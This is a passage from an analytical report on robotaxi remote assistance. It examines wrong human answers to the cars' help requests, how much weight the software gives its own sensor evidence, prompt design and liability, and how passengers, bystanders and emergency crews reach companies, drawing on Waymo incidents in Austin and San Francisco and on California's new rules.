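| Is that shape a person or a reflection? | Whether its other sensors detect a solid object | The car may drive towards a person |
| Is it safe to move after a collision? | Very little, if its sensors don't cover the space underneath | The car may drag someone |

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces Waymo's account to the regulator of a January 2024 incident in San Francisco. The car was standing at a red light when it began to move into the junction. It then detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car without touching it. The obstacle check stopped the car, but it could not correct the mistake about the light and came too late to prevent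 the rider's fall.

Waymo's crash report to NHTSA doesn't mention a remote operator. According to a Forbes article quoted in Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Waymo said that one had given an incorrect command. Anyone who read only the crash report would probably blame the software. Two known cases therefore reveal little about how often assistants are wrong, especially since a wrong answer that causes no crash or citation may never become public.

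Even a low error rate would produce many wrong answers. A fleet driving four million miles a week would receive between 19,000 and 1.4 million answers, based on the earlier estimates of one answered request every 2.8 to 206 miles. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, the fleet would receive between 19 and 1,400 wrong answers a week. Most would be harmless, such as failing to notice a coffee cup left in the cabin.

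### Using what the car already knows

Koopman goes further, arguing that the car's freedom to reject an answer can mean almost nothing in practice. He imagines a tram whose driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. The company moves the driver to a remote centre and replaces the pedals with two buttons. It then automates the tram until the software contacts the human only when it is unsure of a light's colour. Finally, it renames the driver a "remote assistant" without making any technical change. The human's answer may pass through a machine-learning system, but because the purpose of asking is to get the human's decision, training will have made the tram go almost every time the human presses "go".

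The moped case partly counters Koopman's argument, because the car braked despite the remote assistant's answer. But Koopman is right about the decision to enter the junction, which that answer seems to have determined.

A car could give its own evidence more weight. Let a be its estimate, before it asks, that the bus's signals are active, and let e be the share of answers that are wrong. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

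ae / (ae + (1 − a)(1 − e))

Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong, whatever the true state of the signals (an invented number).

| Car's estimate before asking | Chance that signals are active after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

If a car's sensor data made "Yes" 99% likely, the car should still act on that data after a human answers "No". When the data makes both answers equally likely, the car should mostly rely on the human, so it is least able to reject advice when it most needs help.

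But if hitting a child counts as a loss of 10,000 units, as in the earlier example of the rule for asking, even a 2% chance that the signals are active gives driving on an expected loss of up to 200 units, compared with about 5 for another request. The car should therefore need more evidence than a single "No" to pass the bus, while a single "Yes" should be enough to keep it stopped.

The NTSB has not published the Austin car's estimate, but the car stopped first, which suggests that its software had at least some evidence of active signals.

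### Were latency and licences to blame?

Markey's office asks whether the assistant in the Austin case held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The available evidence doesn't support either explanation.

Video delay probably doesn't explain the wrong answer. Waymo's median latency from its American centres is about 150 milliseconds, and even a picture several seconds old should have shown an active school bus. The car stopped for the bus, at least one vehicle passed while the car waited for the answer, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove on. A frozen video feed could have caused the mistake, but nobody has reported one.

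The Waymo assistants without American licences are the half who work overseas, where they must hold a local licence. This assistant was in Michigan, so very probably had an American licence. Answering the question also took observation more than knowledge of the law, since it was not about whether Texas allows a car to pass. Familiarity with American school buses might help someone recognise one quickly, which is a fair argument for local experience, but a lack of familiarity is unlikely to explain an error made in Michigan.

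One error from an American centre doesn't show that the overseas centres are as accurate as the American ones. Waymo could settle the question by publishing each centre's error rate.

### A better question

The Austin prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its lights off, or that the assistant could not make out any signals. The software treated the answer as permission to go, although not being able to make out the signals is a reason to stay. The phrase "active signals" is also vaguer than "flashing red lights" or "extended stop arm."

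The prompt also didn't say what the car would do with the answer. An assistant asked only to label an object may answer less carefully than one who knows that "No" will send the car past a school bus. A safer prompt would ask separately about the vehicle, the lights and the stop arms, include "can't tell" as an answer, and warn that the car will move if all the signals are off. The extra questions would take a few seconds to answer, but the law may require the car to stay stopped during that time anyway.

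In a letter of 3 December, 40 days before the Austin case, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for the criteria that the ADS or remote assistance uses to decide whether a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the remote assistance interface, and requested video of any remote assistance in the incidents under investigation. Similar video from the Austin case on 12 January would show whether the assistant had a clear view of the stop arms.

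Koopman argues that remote assistants know less about a scene than someone in the car, and may not have time to catch up when a request arrives without warning. He imagines a tired call-centre worker pressing "proceed" because a timer is running. He is reasoning here rather than reporting measurements, and there is no evidence that a timer hurried the assistant in Novi.

Taking longer to answer can be worth the delay. Suppose that five more seconds of looking reduce the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, and that the signals are active in half of such requests. If each error costs 10,000 units, the extra time saves an average of 75 units per request. At the earlier price of 2 units per minute of waiting, it costs about 0.2 units. A company that judges assistants by speed should therefore exempt questions like this one.

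Habit can also cause mistakes. People searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, as weapons are in luggage scans. If Waymo's cars mostly asked about school buses parked with their lights off, "No" would nearly always be right, and an assistant could start to expect it. Airport screening systems counter this by inserting pictures of fake weapons among the real scans. A robotaxi company could do the same with recorded scenes whose answers it knows.

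Such tests would also let the company measure q in the rule for asking. But to be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the company would need about 3,000 test questions, all answered correctly.

### When the machine and the human disagree

If the car's own evidence conflicts with the answer, it can ask a second assistant. For the car that was evenly divided and has received one "No", a second assistant whose mistakes were independent of the first's would reduce the expected loss from 200 units to about 4. In practice, both would see the same street through the same cameras, so a passing car that hid the stop arm from one could also hide it from the other. The second assistant should therefore get a later view or a different camera, and should not be told the first answer.

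An even simpler option is for the robotaxi to stay stopped beside a loading school bus until the arms fold in or the bus drives away. Smith objects to robotaxis that pause in live lanes while they wait for help, and on most roads that is a serious problem. But on an undivided road, drivers in both directions have to wait for a loading school bus, so a stationary robotaxi holds up only people who should have stopped anyway. If the bus had broken down or the software had mistaken a parked van for a bus, the car would wait needlessly, so after a minute or two it could pass the question to a more senior team.

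The same default suits the decision whether to move after a collision, which a remote assistant could also have got wrong in the Cruise crash. It would be better to ask whether the assistant can see that the pedestrian is clear of the car, and to keep the car still unless the answer is yes.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

Koopman considers two ways to assign responsibility. One is to hold the assistant liable for negligent advice. He strongly recommends against this, as it would make the assistant what he calls a "moral crumple zone", someone whose main purpose is to take the blame when an automated system fails. School Bus Fleet's headline shows how easily this can happen. The assistant in Novi made a mistake, but Waymo chose how to word the question and what the car would do with a one-word reply.

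Koopman would rather hold the manufacturer responsible for its computer driver's negligence, including when that driver accepts bad advice. This seems better, since only the company can change the prompt, test the assistants or make the car wait for a second answer. Koopman also wants auditable logs of who took part in each remote interaction.

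## What happens when passengers, bystanders or emergency crews raise the alarm?

If a car's software has not detected a problem, a passenger, bystander or police officer may notice it first and will then have to contact the company themselves.

### Who answers, and what they can change

Passengers can call for help most easily. Waymo riders can press a call button on the rear screen, and Zoox riders can use a button above their seats, the screen or the app, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. California's Public Utilities Commission requires companies to give a "timely and complete response" to passengers who contact them, but sets no time limit. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, approved Waymo's latest passenger safety plan, which adds a screen prompt for riders who urgently need support.

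| Channel | Who uses it | What the person who answers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Call button, screen or app | Passengers | Talk to the rider, call 911, arrange another car, pass the problem on |
| Code on the outside of a Waymo car | Police and fire crews | Help an officer get in and take the wheel |
| Emergency phone line | Police, fire crews and dispatchers | Take the report and try to get the car moved |
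| Two-way audio | People in the car or officers beside it | Find out what is happening and give instructions |

The customer support agent who answers a rider may have no tools for advising the car, even though California DMV's *Express Terms*, the January draft of the state's rules, groups customer support with dispatching, remote assistance and remote driving as "remote operations support".

Tesla's letter to Senator Markey describes two triggers for remote assistance, which give the operator different powers. When a rider calls for help, the operator can talk to the rider over two-way audio. When the automated driving system requests help, the operator can advise the car or change its path. The letter doesn't explain whether a rider's complaint about the driving is enough to let an operator change the path.

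Motional's remote agents can't see or hear inside the cabin, so a passenger's report has to reach them through someone else.

Waymo has separate Rider Support staff for passengers. Collisions and other incidents on the road go to its US-based Event Response Team, made up of its most senior assistants. The team deals with the police and towing, talks to riders, and collects the data that regulators require. A report of a car blocking a fire engine would therefore probably end up with this team.

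San Francisco firefighters can phone Waymo and ask a remote operator to move a stalled car, the fire department's deputy chief, Patrick Rabbitt, told city supervisors in March 2026 (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026)). But Waymo stated in its letter that remote assistants give advice only at the ADS's request. Taken literally, this would leave them unable to help a caller if the ADS had not requested it. Waymo has not explained what the operator does when firefighters call. The car may already have a request waiting, which staff can then answer ahead of others, or the Event Response Team may be able to start a session itself.

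### From a phone call to a moving car

A report from someone outside the car has to pass through several steps:

1. The person realises that the car is in trouble and not just waiting.
2. They work out which company runs it and how to reach that company.
3. Somebody at the company answers.
4. The caller explains which car it is.
5. The person who answered passes the case to a colleague who can advise the car or unlock it.
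6. The colleague looks at the scene and acts, and the car accepts or rejects any advice.

The second step can take the longest for someone who has never dealt with a robotaxi. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, told Transport Topics that companies should standardise how crews immobilise a car, open its doors and contact remote staff. He said a firefighter on a four-minute response is not going to look up which company's vehicle is in the way or what type it is.

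Bystanders often call the city instead of the company, as the woman who sat behind two Waymo cars for 50 minutes eventually did. The dispatcher then has to contact the company and may be unable to answer its questions about a car that only the caller can see.

Identifying the car is harder when several identical ones stand at the same junction. A code on the side saves callers from looking up a phone number, and could also identify the car if each has its own code. The company also has to be sure who is calling before it unlocks or moves a car, because a thief could claim to be a police officer. This check also takes time, unless the call comes through a line that only emergency services use.

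### The Austin shooting

The first 911 call about a shooting near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas, came at 1:58 am on 1 March 2026. Three victims and the gunman died, and 15 people were injured. According to The Austin Chronicle, emergency medical services commander Roger Patterson told a city committee in April that a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the call and blocked an ambulance.

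The car was on its way to pick up a rider when it tried to make a U-turn and ended up sideways across the road. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video of what followed.

| Approximate time in the video | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | The car blocks the ambulance while a bystander pleads with it to go |
| 30 seconds | A police officer arrives and scans a code on the car to contact Waymo |
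| 1 minute | The officer gets into the driver's seat |
| Nearly 2 minutes | With Waymo's help, the officer disengages the ADS and drives into a parking garage |

Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes, and the ambulance had taken another route by the time it ended. An earlier report, Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), describes the officer talking to the company through the car's speakers, so the officer probably used both the code and the two-way audio.

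This process probably could not go much faster. Austin trains its emergency crews to deal with driverless cars, the code was on the car, and Waymo answered quickly. The car also had a steering wheel, which Zoox's purpose-built robotaxis lack. Even so, a police officer spent about a minute and a half moving it during a mass shooting.

Minutes after the first blockage, firefighters found a second one, which lasted longer. Four or five Waymo cars were stopped together at Sixth and Guadalupe streets, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

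City officials said the first blockage did not affect patient care. The Austin Chronicle reports no such assurance about the second, which received much less attention, perhaps because there was no viral video of it.

Public accounts don't establish whether any of the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe had already requested help. They may have been giving way to the emergency vehicles around them, in which case the software would have classified standing still as correct. Police lieutenant William White told the committee that automated vehicles had struggled since July 2023 to respond to people directing traffic, and that they obeyed traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed officers.

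Austin also expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet (300 metres) away from major emergencies by marking a zone, called a geofence, on the map. Patterson said the zone on 1 March was much smaller, and city staff said it was not set up quickly. Waymo did not attend the April meeting. It told The Austin Chronicle that it had given officials a confidential account of the event, including planned improvements to its emergency procedures.

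### Complaints and long waits in San Francisco

San Francisco's fire crews had raised similar problems three years earlier, when Cruise and Waymo were both running driverless cars in the city. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reports that the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year by 7 August. Some cars blocked crews travelling to an emergency or the entrance of a fire station. Others drove into the department's operations, or hit or nearly hit staff and equipment.

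A phone line is more useful when a robotaxi is parked in the way than when it is moving. If a parked robotaxi blocks a station door, the crew can call and wait for it to move, although this delays them. But a call is usually too slow to stop a moving car from driving over a fire hose. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, reversed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water.

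During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's emergency phone line was overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the blackout, SFCTA reports.

Mayor Daniel Lurie bypassed the emergency line and texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire on Grant Avenue. He kept sending locations for another three hours (Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026)). Waymo suspended its service nine minutes after the first text, though it has not said that the text prompted the decision. Axios reports that Lurie later asked for a direct line of communication.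 Texts from the mayor are a poor substitute for an emergency line because only he can send them, and he has to know where the cars are.

Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the emergency line. Calls from people therefore failed at the same time as the cars' own requests, which is when those calls matter most. Waymo could avoid this by giving the line dedicated staff, even if they are idle on most days. It has since given the line's dispatchers more training, and Waymo's Sam Cooper told the supervisors that the company took full responsibility for the communication gaps.

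LightSource reports that a member of the public also told the city's 311 line about a motionless Waymo car at a dark junction soon after the power went out, at least two hours before the requests surged at about 5 pm. A shared count of such reports could have warned the company, although one stalled car doesn't prove that hundreds more will follow.

### Sleeping riders

Sometimes the company raises the alarm itself. Ditto Kasendar, a Waymo rider in Los Angeles, fell asleep on a six-minute trip home from a party. A remote worker tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers and finally called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended.

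Emergency crews in Austin call such riders "sleepers". According to Patterson, the city had 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, and about 3% of those calls ended with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such calls in 2025, but San Francisco has not published its own figure.

Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* reports that San Francisco officials once complained to the state that Cruise staff had called 911 three times in a couple of months for riders who did not answer the voice link and turned out to be asleep.

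These alarms happen because the remote worker can find out so little about the rider. A taxi driver can shake a passenger awake, but the remote worker has only a speaker and cabin cameras, and a sleeping rider can look much like an unconscious one. Company protocols therefore often require a 911 call if the rider doesn't respond. If the worker can't tell whether the rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack and send a large response.

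At a rate of 3%, crews answer about 32 calls for sleeping riders for each one who goes to hospital. Calling is still the right choice if leaving a seriously ill rider without help is more than about 33 times as bad as an unneeded call, and it surely is. But the city pays for the crew, so the company bears almost none of the cost. Bryant Walker Smith told Transport Topics that a company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility.

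Kasendar's case also suggests that the process can be too slow for the rare rider who is really ill. If he had been having a heart attack, help would have come far too late. The company could call for help sooner, but that would cause even more unneeded alarms, since some riders wake up on their own after a few minutes. A sensor that detects breathing would help with both problems. The worker could call at once for a rider who wasn't breathing, and the company could send its own staff to wake the others.

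Cabin monitoring also raises alarms that are clearly needed. In December 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco detected "unusual activity". A worker called to check, learned that the passenger was giving birth, and contacted 911.

In another case, Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police because two 15-year-old riders were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it, according to Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. Presumably, Waymo can also stop a car that a rider or police officer reports as dangerous.

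### California's rules

California now sets time limits for parts of this process. From 1 July 2026, AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, requires companies that run driverless cars to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and fit every car with a two-way voice device that lets those officials talk to the company, according to the California State Assembly.

Rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require companies to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Companies must also give crews access to a manual override and annually update their plans for working with them.

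The 30-second limit would have cut the San Francisco dispatcher's wait by more than 99%, but it covers only the third of the six steps. If each of the other five also took 30 seconds, the car would start moving three minutes after it got into trouble. The limit will be hardest to meet in a disaster, when many crews call at once, so a company has to staff its line with enough people to handle that many calls. There seem to be no public figures yet on how quickly companies have answered since July.

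The same rules let emergency officials, including dispatchers, send companies an electronic message that marks an area for cars to leave or avoid. The message must include the location and how long the restriction will initially last. A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out of the area. According to the DMV, cars inside must leave, no others may enter, and a company that violates the restriction can have its permit restricted or suspended.

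The manufacturer has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave the area, but they don't have to be out by then. An earlier draft banned cars from operating in the area until officials reopened it. Companies objected that this went beyond AB 1777, and the California DMV changed the definition so that the manufacturer "must issue direction" to its fleet to leave or avoid the area (*Final Statement of Reasons*). A company could therefore send the instruction on time while one of its cars remained stuck in the area behind an ambulance.

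These zones could prevent problems that a phone call can only shorten. In Austin, the first car blocked the ambulance about eight minutes after the first 911 call. Under California's rule, a message sent within six minutes of that call should have led Waymo to warn its cars in time, provided the zone included Nueces Street. But someone would have had to send it during the first minutes of a mass shooting. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments have suggested automating these messages by sending their "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software. Cooper could not commit to that at the March hearing.

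Other states require less. Since the end of May 2026, companies in Texas have had to give the state a plan explaining how emergency crews should deal with their cars, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Texas cities can't set their own rules. In July, NHTSA wrote to companies that some cars were driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and cones and obstructing ambulances. It urged the companies to find solutions and promised meetings to check on progress.

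### Which missed requests can people catch?

The main weakness of the car's own triggers is that they can miss errors the software makes with high confidence. A passenger, bystander or emergency worker can raise the alarm about such an error, but only if they are there, recognise it and reach the company in time.

| Missed or delayed request | Who might have raised the alarm | Was there enough time? |
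|---|---|---|
| Cars waiting for answers at dark junctions | Drivers, police, dispatchers | Yes, but Waymo's emergency line was overloaded |
| A car driving along a closed freeway lane | Passengers, road workers | Perhaps, if someone had answered at once |
| A car passing a stopped school bus | The bus driver, parents | No, it takes only seconds |
| The Cruise car with a pedestrian underneath | Bystanders | No, it moved again almost immediately |
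| An empty car driving into flood water | Possibly nobody | No |

These channels therefore work better when a car has stopped than when it keeps moving. An alarm is also less likely when the car is empty, as it was in the last two cases.

Even passengers may not get help when they call. Elliot Slade said nobody picked up while his Waymo car sped through a construction zone. In Samuels's *Austin Rider Says Waymo Wouldn't Stop Veering Into Oncoming Traffic*, another rider describes calling support in February 2026 and finding "no sense of care or urgency". These are individual accounts, but both riders needed the car to respond within seconds, and a support agent who has to ask questions and pass the case on can't work that fast.

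A company could shorten this by having the car respond directly to the rider's alarm. As soon as a rider pressed the urgent prompt, the car would slow down, look for a safe place to stop and request remote assistance itself, while a support agent talked to the rider. Some riders would press the prompt by mistake or as a joke, but a car that pulls over unnecessarily usually loses only a minute or two, much less than an ambulance crew loses when it is called to a rider who is only asleep.

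A report made after a mistake can still prevent later ones if the company acts on it. The Austin school district met Waymo in November 2025 about cars passing its buses and asked the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that Waymo at first rejected the district's view that the cars endangered students, and refused to pause. Waymo updated its software that month, but the violations continued. By March, the district's police had issued at least 25 tickets, and Waymo had paid all of them on time.
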